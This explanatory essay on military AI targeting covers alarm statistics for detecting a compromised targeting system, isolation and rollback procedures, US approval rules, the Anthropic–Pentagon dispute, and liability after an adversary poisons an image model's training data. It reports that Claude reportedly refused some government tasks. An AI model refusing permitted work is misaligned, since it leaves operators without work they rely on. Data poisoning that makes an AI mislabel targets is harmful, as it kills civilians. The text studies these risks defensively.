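If a command runs 1,000 such systems for 100 days, it has 100,000 days of use, of which 100 are compromised. The alarm goes off on 90 of those and on 999 of the 99,900 sound days. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms are real, so the chance that a given alarm indicates a compromise is about 8 percent. The chance is low because sound days far outnumber compromised ones. In general, if *b* is the share of days with a compromise, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the chance is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

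If the staff follows each alarm with a second check that is equally accurate and independent of the first, the second check confirms 81 of the 90 real alarms but only about 10 of the 999 false ones. If both checks raise an alarm, the chance of compromise is about 89 percent. If the second check finds nothing, the chance falls to about 0.9 percent, which is still nine times the normal level.

Two alarms are much weaker evidence of compromise if the checks are not independent. For example, if fog disturbs both checks, so that the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, the chance of compromise after two alarms is only about 14 percent.

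The meaning of an alarm also depends on the starting risk of compromise. If the staff thinks that risk rises to 1 day in 50 in week five, when the brigades reach the bridge, a single alarm means about a 65 percent chance that the system is compromised. The detection rate is the least reliable figure, because the staff can measure it only with attacks it has staged itself. If Arden's real method sets off the alarm only 30 percent of the time, the staff will get no alarm for most compromises.

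### From limiting the system to isolating it

A commander who switched the system off at every alarm would usually be switching off a sound one, and Arden could deliberately provoke such shutdowns. Waiting for certainty, however, would leave a corrupted system in charge of convoys. The right response depends on how much harm each step would do.

Suppose a compromised system does 100 units of harm a day if nobody intervenes. Limiting its authority prevents 60 units of that harm but causes 2 by slowing work. Isolating it and working by hand prevents all 100 but causes 20. If *p* is the chance of compromise, limiting is worthwhile when 60*p* is greater than 2, which means *p* is above about 3 percent. Isolating is better than limiting when the extra 40*p* it prevents is greater than the extra 18 it causes, which means *p* is above 45 percent.

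| What the staff has seen | Chance of compromise | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm | About 0.01 percent | Normal use and routine checks |
| One alarm | About 8 percent | Limit authority, save the evidence and run an independent check |
| One alarm, then a clear second check | About 0.9 percent | Restore authority and watch more closely |
| Two independent alarms | About 89 percent | Isolate the system, warn other users, recheck decisions and work by hand |

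In week five, the single alarm at 65 percent would already justify isolating the system. The harm from a compromise and the burden of manual work may both double that week, but if all the figures double, the thresholds stay the same.

*Limiting authority* means the supply software can no longer reroute convoys without approval, agents lose permission to send orders, and every proposed strike needs evidence from outside the system. The officer on watch should be able to order this immediately, since it causes little disruption and is easy to undo. Isolation has wider effects and should require approval from the commander or a named deputy.

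At the first alarm, the staff should save the model file, inputs, outputs and logs for engineers before anyone restarts or reinstalls anything. If a second alarm follows, the staff should cut the system off from live data, updates and anything that can act on its output, but keep a copy running on a separate machine to study.

Loading an earlier version of the software works if the fault arrived in a recent update. The Department of Defense's manual tells testers to support such rollbacks, along with "safer modes" for a system that performs badly, and the Department of War's instruction requires ways to roll software back. A rollback doesn't help if someone planted a trigger before the earlier version was released, which is one reason to keep provenance records.

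The staff should warn other users by a route that does not pass through the suspect system, and should include the version number, the time of the first alarm and what they saw. After one alarm, they can simply ask other headquarters to run their own checks. After two, they should tell those headquarters to stop relying on that version, and ask allies to stop acting on targets they received from it.

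Staff then have to recheck decisions that relied on the system, starting with those they can still change. At Belmar, that means convoys on the road and strikes not yet launched, then the positions of the reserve battalion and air defence battery, and then past strikes. Staff can't leave past strikes for long, because people at the site may need help. The work goes much faster if the headquarters has recorded which outputs each decision used, because otherwise officers have to reconstruct this from memory.

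### Working by hand

In the Belmar example, 20 reviewers can handle 480 targets a day with the software and 160 without it. The second figure assumes they still know how to do the work. *Technical, Organisational, And Strategic Dimensions In Defence-Critical Contexts* cites research finding that people who often use AI for a task lose skill at it, and compares this with the decline in navigation skills after satellite positioning became common. It gives no figures for planning staffs, so a headquarters would have to time its own officers. If lack of practice raises the time per target from 60 minutes to 90, the reviewers will handle about 107 a day.

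Practice also reduces capacity. One way to spread the loss over time is to have a different reviewer work by hand each day, using original images and intercepts. That person handles 8 targets instead of 24, so the headquarters loses 16 reviews a day, or about 3 percent of its capacity. Each reviewer gets a day of practice in every 20. The headquarters can also monitor the software by comparing the reviewer's 8 unaided assessments with the software's assessments of the same targets.

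This doesn't prepare the headquarters to switch over all at once. That requires a full rehearsal, preferably before the campaign, in which instructors corrupt a feed without warning and the staff has to notice, isolate the system and keep working for a day. The Department of Defense's manual already calls for testers to evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. A rehearsal would extend that evaluation from individual users to the whole staff.

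Officers working by hand also need an up-to-date offline copy of the no-strike list, the coalition's positions, and its truck and fuel counts so that they can start at once. They should rebuild the enemy positions from original reports, beginning with the areas where the brigades are about to move, because copying them from the corrupted map would carry its errors into the manual plan.

Even a practised staff will run a smaller campaign without the system. The commander should decide in advance which work continues when capacity falls from 480 targets to 160. For example, the staff might keep launchers that threaten the ports on the list and defer fuel depots.

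### Returning the system to use

A system that starts behaving normally again may still be compromised, because Arden may just have stopped using the trigger. Engineers should find the cause, or replace every part that could contain it, before the system returns to use. The new version should then pass test cases that its supplier has never seen, including some modelled on the attack. The staff must also remove whatever the old version added to the map, the target list and allies' databases, or a sound model will start with false information.

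The last test is to run the system alongside the people doing the work by hand, without letting it affect any orders. At 160 targets a day, two days give 320 comparisons. If the system makes no serious errors, its true error rate is probably below about 1 percent under those conditions. This result doesn't rule out another trigger, so the system should regain authority in steps, starting with drafting and ending with unsupervised convoy routing.

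In US practice, an "authorizing official" accepts the cybersecurity risk of running a system. Under the Department of Defense's guide, this official makes the final decision on whether a new model needs a fresh authorisation, which the guide recommends whenever the risk has changed, but is not responsible for how well the model performs. Returning a system to service after a compromise therefore needs more than one person's judgment. The authorising official can clear its security, independent testers can report on its performance, and the commander can decide whether the campaign needs it. The supplier should provide evidence but have no say in the decision, because its contract and reputation are at stake.

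The commander should not be able to overrule the other two, because the pressure to regain the system's speed will be strongest when the system is least proven. Returning it to limited use may still make sense in an emergency. US rules allow an authorisation with conditions, and the Belmar headquarters could use one to let the software draft convoy routes for officers to check, while barring it from work on targets.

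### Whether the checks cancel the speed

These checks can take much less time than the software saves. In the earlier example, a single strike took 46 minutes without software and about 30 with software that drafts the options. If comparison with an independent source adds 4 minutes, the strike takes about 34, and the headquarters keeps about three quarters of the time saved. Most other checks run in the background and don't delay strikes.

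The loss of output over the whole campaign is also modest on the figures used here. From a capacity of 480 targets a day, manual practice takes 16 and an hour spent on disagreements takes 3. If a false alarm halves output on one day in 100, the average falls by another 2 or 3 a day, to about 459. A real compromise that forces three days of manual work in a forty-day campaign lowers the average to about 436, which is still more than two and a half times what the staff could do by hand.

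These figures are invented, and a less favourable set would give a different answer. The objection is strongest for air defence, which leaves no time to compare each output with another source, so the checks have to come before and after the attack. It also applies to tools that save little time. If software saves an officer ten minutes on a plan that then needs a ten-minute check, the officer may as well write the plan without it.

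## Approving weapons and AI tools under national rules

The Belmar headquarters can decide how to test a system and when to switch it off, but national rules determine whether it may have the system. These rules are strictest for machines that can fire. In the United States, a drone that selects its own targets normally needs approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Software that ranks targets for a whole theatre needs no approval at that level, although it can affect far more strikes.

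### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Paul Scharre led the working group that drafted the original, according to the introduction to *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023). The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flow chart and a working group to help officials apply it. Experts told Breaking Defense that the new version imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

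The directive's central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association, a Washington advocacy group, noted that neither version of the directive defines "appropriate".

Other provisions make the phrase more specific. Operators must be able to understand which actions the weapon will take and which they must take themselves. They need training, feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator.

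The directive does not require a human in the loop. It sets out how to approve autonomous weapons, which attack without an operator's approval for each target. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by choosing the area, the hours and the type of target, and then have no say in the individual attacks. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible Pentagon office in 2023, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Officials who say that a human is always in the loop are describing a practice or making a promise that the directive does not require.

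Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the development decision, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the fielding decision. Four groups of weapons are exempt from this senior review:

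- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to work as autonomous ones;
- weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle, ship or aircraft against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they engage only equipment;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels under the same two conditions;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

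The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, mines, unarmed platforms or systems that are not weapons. Horowitz told DefenseScoop (2023) that several other policies already covered cyber systems. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

It is hard to tell how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon was known to have gone through the review. In January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. Either no weapon had needed the review, or officials had carried it out without telling the public.

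### A drone that selects its own targets

Suppose US forces in the Belmar coalition want a drone that can search an area twenty kilometres across for one model of Arden launcher and attack up to four. No officer would select the individual launchers, so the drone is an autonomous weapon. It is not exempt, because it attacks rather than defending a base or vehicle, and its missiles are lethal.

Before formal development, the three officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, such as a milk tanker on the same road. They also need a plan for realistic tests and a completed preliminary legal review.

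Before the drone can be fielded, the Department of Defense requires tests under realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, repeated cybersecurity tests, and a search for unanticipated behaviour. Testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the drone quickly enough to correct faults found later. The officials must confirm that training is adequate and that lawyers have completed a full review of the weapon.

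The directive requires "sufficient confidence" but sets no numerical pass mark for these tests, so the standard depends on how much evidence officials demand. If the drone makes no mistakes in 30 trials, its true error rate could still be nearly 10 percent. If it makes none in 300, the rate is probably below 1 percent. A summary reporting "no errors in testing" would be accurate in both cases.

The directive covers hostile interference fairly thoroughly. It lists enemy action among the causes of failure and requires protection against tampering. Once the drone is in service, someone must monitor for changes in its surroundings, data and use that could make it fail. Operators must be able to deactivate it if it behaves unexpectedly.

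But the directive requires only an acceptable risk of unintended attacks, and points out that requiring the lowest possible risk could mean never attacking anything. A procedure for deactivating the drone is also useless while Arden is jamming the radio link, so the officials would have to rely on limits built into the drone. If the drone stops searching after 30 minutes and Arden cuts the link after 10, nobody can control it for the remaining 20 minutes, and it can still fire all four missiles in that time.

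### Software that ranks a theatre's targets

The coalition's targeting software proposes 1,000 targets a day but does not release weapons. The directive does not cover it because it is a separate planning tool. The drone can hit at most four targets per flight, while the software will propose 40,000 targets in a forty-day campaign.

Extending the directive to such software would not by itself bring it before the three officials. Even if the Pentagon treated the software and the missiles it recommends as a single weapon system, an officer would still select each target, so the system would be semi-autonomous and exempt from senior review. To change the outcome, the Pentagon would have to base the review requirement on both how many strikes a system can influence and who selects the target.

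The present arrangement exists because a person stands between the software and the strike, and because three of the Pentagon's most senior officials cannot examine every planning tool. But the protection that person provides depends on how well they review the targets, and the directive sets no minimum time or evidence for selecting one. An operator who approves a list of 50 targets with one click has formally selected all 50.

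If a command connects the software directly to armed drones so that they attack whatever it ranks highest, the combined system then needs senior review because it selects and engages targets without an operator. Regional commanders are responsible for ensuring that nobody modifies or uses an exempt weapon in this way without approval.

Several other rules apply to the ranking software while it remains a separate tool. The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, adopted in 2020, make people responsible for how they use AI. They also call for methods that staff can audit, testing throughout a system's life, and the ability to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly. The testing manual and cybersecurity guide from the previous section address much of the technical work, although the manual does not cover language models.

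The Pentagon's law-of-war directive and its instruction on reducing civilian harm apply to military operations whatever software the staff uses. *DTM-26-001* (2026), a June memorandum from the Department of War, lists both as references, which suggests that they were still in force. But Hegseth had already made deep cuts to the units that work on civilian harm.

| Question | Drone that selects its own targets | Software that ranks targets |
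|---|---|---|
| Does Directive 3000.09 apply? | Yes | No, while it is separate from a weapon |
| Who approves it? | Three senior officials, at two stages | No equivalent panel, though an official must accept the cybersecurity risk |
| What must tests cover? | Realistic conditions, an adaptive enemy, cyber-attack and unanticipated behaviour | General rules for AI and software, with a gap for language models |
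| What do lawyers review? | The weapon itself, before fielding | Mainly the strikes that result from its proposals |

These rules place obligations on testers, security officials, lawyers and commanders, but none requires a senior official to decide whether software should rank targets for a whole theatre at all.

### NSPM-11 and the update to the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, NSPM-11, which replaced one from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of the directive every year after that.

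The order gives little detail on what should change. The update must ensure that the AI systems the military adopts "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and fit the memorandum's wider policy. This passage does not mention human judgment over the use of force, so the update could keep, change or remove the directive's central phrase. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) told clients that the update might radically change the American approach to AI-enabled warfare. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the "relatively obscure" directive as central to a fierce argument in Washington over whether the rules for AI-assisted bombing are adequate.

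It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, because no official text or reliable report of a finished version appears to be public. According to the Romanian report that relayed the Washington Post's story, officials were still revising the directive in September. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have finished the update without publishing it, as it did with its new targeting doctrine in April. The 2023 text remains the best public guide to US policy, but it may be out of date.

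Other parts of NSPM-11 apply to decision-support systems. All AI that national security agencies adopt must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. In the memorandum, "controllability" means the ability to monitor a system and its results and to take corrective action, a requirement that a human on the loop can satisfy. The memorandum also ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems within 90 days, and standard testing methods and baseline security practices within 120 days. A rule for targeting software could appear in any of these, or in the classified annex that the memorandum provides for.

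*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the US privacy group EPIC, accuses the memorandum of paying only "lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum's accountability section does make commanders at every level answerable for protecting free speech, privacy and the civil liberties of Americans, but it does not mention foreign civilians whom a faulty target list might endanger.

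### A command for autonomous warfare, and faster approvals

The Pentagon is also changing who buys and fields these weapons. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced plans for a US Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command's initial capability. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. The memo describes the mission as building cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers.

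Vincent reports that a new command of this kind must be authorised by law. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as with US Space Command in 2019. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The memo says Hegseth can delegate his existing authority if Congress does not act.

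A rival proposal in the Senate's defence bill would create a similar command with authority over its own operational tests. This could make testing faster and more realistic, because the testers would know how units use drones. But a command created to field autonomous weapons quickly would also be responsible for producing the evidence on whether they are ready. That would make the directive's three officials, who sit outside such a command, a more important check.

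A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September sets out a faster way to approve defences against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes its terms. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. Officials must issue interim approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, and commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

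There is a strong case for approving defences against drones quickly, since a base under attack cannot wait a year for paperwork and many of these defences would be exempt from senior review anyway. Approving targeting software on the same terms would be riskier, because retraining can change the mistakes an AI model makes even if its name stays the same, while a radar-guided gun usually changes little from month to month.

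### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon has also argued with a supplier over who may set limits on military AI. It began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract. The Pentagon later wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

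A fully autonomous weapon can be lawful. Directive 3000.09 provides a way to approve one, and the Pentagon can waive or rewrite that directive. A supplier that agrees to let the Pentagon use its product for "all lawful purposes" therefore agrees in advance to any lawful use the Pentagon later permits.

After the talks failed, Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February and 3 March 2026. They ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

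#### The government's case

The government argues that a supplier able to restrict a system is a risk to the forces that depend on it. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted this argument in his majority opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes his finding that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might change Claude's design to block national-security functions. Anthropic acknowledges that it builds restrictions into the model. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the supply chain risk designation depends on a supplier's actions, not its motives.

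Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited occasions when the model had reportedly refused government tasks, though Anthropic later resolved those problems.

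Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses. A commander has a practical reason to agree. If the supplier's restrictions stop the Belmar headquarters' model from ranking targets on the morning the brigades reach the bridge, the staff loses as many hours as it would in a power cut.

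#### The company's case

Anthropic's supporters distinguish a limit that a supplier discloses from sabotage. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued in her dissent that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not among the risks the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). In its petition for rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility, and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

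Seventeen former national security officials supported the company in October. They argued that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before formally making it and supplied the reasons afterwards. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that they also warned that developers will hesitate to build in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

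A command's staff can test for a known restriction before a campaign and arrange a second supplier for the affected tasks, but it cannot plan around an undisclosed change. Much of the government's evidence concerned known restrictions. Its argument about updates applies to any company that trains a model and can update it, not only Anthropic. However, restrictions trained into a model are less precise than a contract and may block tasks that both sides consider acceptable, and a staff may discover this only when it needs the answer.

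As a narrower remedy, NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify a system that forces depend on. This would protect a headquarters from a sudden shutdown or an unannounced update. It would not remove restrictions that the developer had already trained into the model, so the Pentagon would still have to accept them, negotiate or buy another model.

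#### The legal position

The result so far is split because the government relied on two laws, as Anthropic (2026) set out in its appeal brief. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the designation under one of them was unlawful. She found that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" and had no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its model.

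In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law while the case continued. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority had "no quarrel" with the California findings, because the law before it does not require a bad motive.

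The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. The September ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

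### Britain and China

British policy uses different words for the human role. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education site, quotes two Ministry of Defence documents. Joint Service Publication 936, from November 2024, requires "appropriate human oversight". The policy statement *Ambitious, safe, responsible* refers to "meaningful human control" achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". NATO's principles, which apply to Britain and the United States, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility.

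"Control" sounds stricter than the American "judgment", because a commander who launches the drone and then loses contact has exercised judgment but no longer controls it. In practice, the difference depends on how officials interpret "appropriate", a word that appears in all of these policies. The British wording would allow officials to decide that an air defence gun needs only a supervisor and that a strike in a town needs an officer's approval, so it does not by itself require a human in the loop for every attack.

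Britain may be considering wider use of AI in targeting, but there is little public evidence of this. 72news.ru's *Bloomberg узнал о внедрении Пентагоном ИИ при выборе военных целей*, a Russian news report from 2026, mentions in one line that, according to the Financial Times, Britain might let AI choose targets in war. "Choose" could mean that software would propose targets for an officer to approve, as it already does in several armed forces, or that it would attack them without approval. Only the second would clearly test the British commitment to meaningful human control.

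China has set out its position mainly in diplomatic papers. In a 2022 working paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it separated "unacceptable" weapons from "acceptable" ones. It described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout a task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate, and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all of these features to be unacceptable, the category is very narrow. The coalition's drone would fall outside it because its operator can call it back.

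The paper is a negotiating position and does not explain how the Chinese armed forces approve a weapon. China does not appear to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Its practice is therefore harder to judge than American practice, but its internal rules are not necessarily looser.

### Renewing approval after an update or a compromise

An approval applies to the system that officials examined, but an AI system can change within days. The US rules are much clearer about updates than about suspected compromises.

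| US rule | After a model update | After a suspected compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09, weapons that need senior review | A new senior review if the weapon differs substantially, otherwise further tests | Monitoring and further tests, but approval does not expressly lapse |
| Directive 3000.09, exempt weapons | Further tests, with senior review only if the weapon is no longer exempt | The same |
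| NSPM-11, all national security AI | The government must know of and approve a supplier's material changes | A definition of incident response, but no rule on renewing approval |
| Cybersecurity guide, including decision-support systems | A new security authorisation recommended if the risk has changed | The same recommendation |

The directive requires a new senior review of the drone if a modified version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures. The directive does not define "substantially". Suppose each weekly update changes how the drone labels 2 percent of vehicles. No single update looks substantial, but after five updates the drone could label as many as 10 percent differently from the version officials approved. Because the directive bases the comparison on the approved version, the drone's owners should compare each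 update with that version instead of with the previous update.

The directive also requires that engineers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly. But even if they had a fix within a day of Arden adopting a new disguise in week two, the fix would need two rounds of approval in Washington if it counted as a substantial change. In a forty-day campaign, the coalition would probably have to ask for a waiver, keep using the old version or ground the drone.

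A secret compromise would not start a new review, because nobody would know there was a modified version to submit. Once the staff suspects a compromise, the directive's best protection is the more general duty of regional commanders to use weapons consistently with their design, testing and certification. If Arden has altered the drone's software, the drone no longer matches the one the testers examined, and a commander with good evidence of this would struggle to justify launching it. The directive does not specify how much evidence should be enough to ground the drone, or who can return it to service.

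Decision-support systems can change even more without a senior official's approval. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its workflows in 2026, and according to press reports, Claude had ranked targets inside Maven. Replacing it is a bigger change than an ordinary update, because the new model will have different weaknesses and officers' experience of the old one may mislead them. The replacement may need new tests and a new security authorisation, but no public US rule requires a senior official to approve its use for ranking targets.

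The British phrases and China's working paper describe how much human involvement a system needs but do not specify when approval must be renewed. Britain's detailed procedures may specify this.

A command can add its own conditions without waiting for national policy. The Belmar headquarters could approve each version of its ranking software by number, so that approval does not carry over when the supplier changes the model. It could also suspend approval automatically after two independent alarms. Weekly retraining would produce about five new versions over the forty-day campaign. If officers and engineers need three hours to test and sign for each one, this would take about 15 hours in total. The headquarters can keep using the previous version while they test the new one.

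## Assigning legal responsibility and agreeing international limits

If a headquarters records which version of its software was running, investigators can later work out what went wrong. Deciding who is legally responsible for any deaths is a separate problem, and it is especially hard when an enemy caused the error but one of the headquarters' own officers approved the strike.

In this invented case, Arden altered some of the images used to train the coalition's image model months before the campaign. In week five, the model labels a milk tanker outside a dairy as a missile launcher. The duty officer sees the label, a matching radio intercept on the fused map and an estimate that no civilians are nearby, and approves a missile strike that kills seven dairy workers.

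### What the law required before the strike

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs strikes like this one. Many of its targeting rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

*Distinction* means forces may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. The tanker and the workers were civilian, but the officer aimed at what looked like a launcher, so the strike was a mistake about the target rather than a deliberate attack on civilians.

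*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The software estimated that the strike would destroy one launcher and hurt nobody, which would easily pass this test. In fact there was no launcher and seven people died, so the strike fails the test on the true figures. A court would ask what a reasonable person would have concluded from all the information available, so the software's estimate would not be enough to decide whether the strike was proportionate.

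*Precautions* matter most in this case. Under Article 57 of the Protocol, the people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and must call off the attack if they learn that it is. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. If they still doubt whether a place that normally serves civilians has a military use, they must presume that it does not. If a coalition drone could have filmed the dairy for two minutes and shown workers loading milk, verification was feasible and somebody failed to carry it out.

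The Lieber Institute's *AI-Enabled Offensive Cyber Operations* (2025), by two professors at the Netherlands Defence Academy, argues that these duties are difficult mainly because words such as "excessive" and "feasible" are ambiguous, whether or not AI is used.

The United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Türkiye are among the states that have not joined the Protocol. The core of these rules still binds them as customary law, which is based on what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. It is less settled whether the finer points also bind them.

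Article 36 of the Protocol applies much earlier. A state that develops or buys a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The missile clearly needs this review. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets needs it too, because a recommendation may not be a "means or method of warfare". The United States reviews its weapons under national policy.

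A review might not have protected the dairy workers. Reviewers would have seen a different model before Arden tampered with it, and later reviewers might never have tested it on the kind of tanker that would reveal the tampering. Lieber Institute writers also ask whether Article 36 reviews can cope with systems that adapt, since these may behave differently after the review. With weekly retraining, one review would cover only one version of the Belmar model.

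### The officer and the commander

Breaking a rule of targeting law is not always a crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court covers attacks intentionally directed at civilians, and the officer did not intend that. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a wider standard, under which recklessness could be enough but carelessness was not. If the officer made the usual checks and had no reason for doubt, a war crime conviction is very unlikely. A national military court might still punish an officer who skipped a required check.

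The commander may be responsible, because commanders who plan or decide on attacks have their own duty to take precautions. If this commander set a pace that left three minutes per target, or put the software into use without any independent source to check it against, that decision is open to legal scrutiny even though the commander never saw the tanker.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known of them and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine does not apply if the subordinate committed no crime. It also does not cover the software's error, because a model is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime.

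### The two states and the supplier

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do in war. Victims have to show that the state broke a rule, but they do not have to identify a guilty individual. Suppose the tester used only images that the developer had chosen, the planners arranged no independent imagery and the officer had three minutes. Perhaps none of these people committed a crime, but together these facts could show that the state did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The UN mission's finding on the Minab school strike also rested on the failure to verify. If the state took every feasible precaution and Arden still deceived it, most lawyers would probably find no breach.

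A state that breaches the rule owes compensation, but the victims may have no court where they can claim it. The International Court of Justice hears cases only between states, and only if both have accepted its jurisdiction.

Arden's responsibility depends on the purpose of its tampering. Deceiving an enemy is lawful in itself, and the Protocol lists camouflage, decoys and false information as permitted ruses. Making the coalition overlook launchers resembles camouflage. But a force that fakes civilian status to kill may commit perfidy, which is illegal, and disguising a launcher as a farm trailer until it fires comes close to perfidy.

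Steering the coalition's missiles towards milk tankers is much worse. The Protocol's strictest rules apply to "attacks", meaning acts of violence against the adversary. According to a Lieber Institute analysis, an operation meets this definition if it can reasonably be expected to cause injury, death or physical damage, but states disagree about whether cyber operations without physical effects qualify. Deaths at a dairy are physical, so the dispute here would be about causation, because a coalition officer's decision came between the tampering and the missile. If Arden intended the deaths, it seems right to treat the coalition's missile as Arden's instrument. Even if the tampering was not an attack, Arden had a duty to take constant care to spare civilians.

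Arden's guilt would not excuse the coalition, since both can be responsible for the same deaths. Proving Arden's part would be difficult because tracing a cyber operation to a state is often slow and uncertain. The coalition would also have a motive to blame sabotage for an ordinary mistake, so an investigator should not accept that explanation without seeing the altered images or the model file.

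The supplier is the hardest party to hold responsible under the law of war. The International Criminal Court tries people, not companies, and it could normally convict an employee only for knowingly helping with a crime. A corrupt worker who altered the images for Arden might meet that test, but a manager who failed to notice would not. That leaves contracts and national liability law. The US Supreme Court decided in 1988 that a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about that the government did not. A supplier that noticed a suspicious change in its training data and kept quiet could therefore lose this protection.

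### A warning, a few seconds or an order

The answers change with what the officer knew, how much time there was and what instructions the officer had.

| Circumstance | The officer | The commander and the state |
|---|---|---|
| The officer had reason to suspect the system | Must check further, and may be reckless to approve without doing so | Must explain why the system was still in use |
| The officer had seconds to decide | Has to do less, because less is feasible | Must explain why there was so little time |
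| The command had told the officer to rely on the system | Has a stronger excuse, unless the order was plainly unlawful | Must show good grounds for the order |

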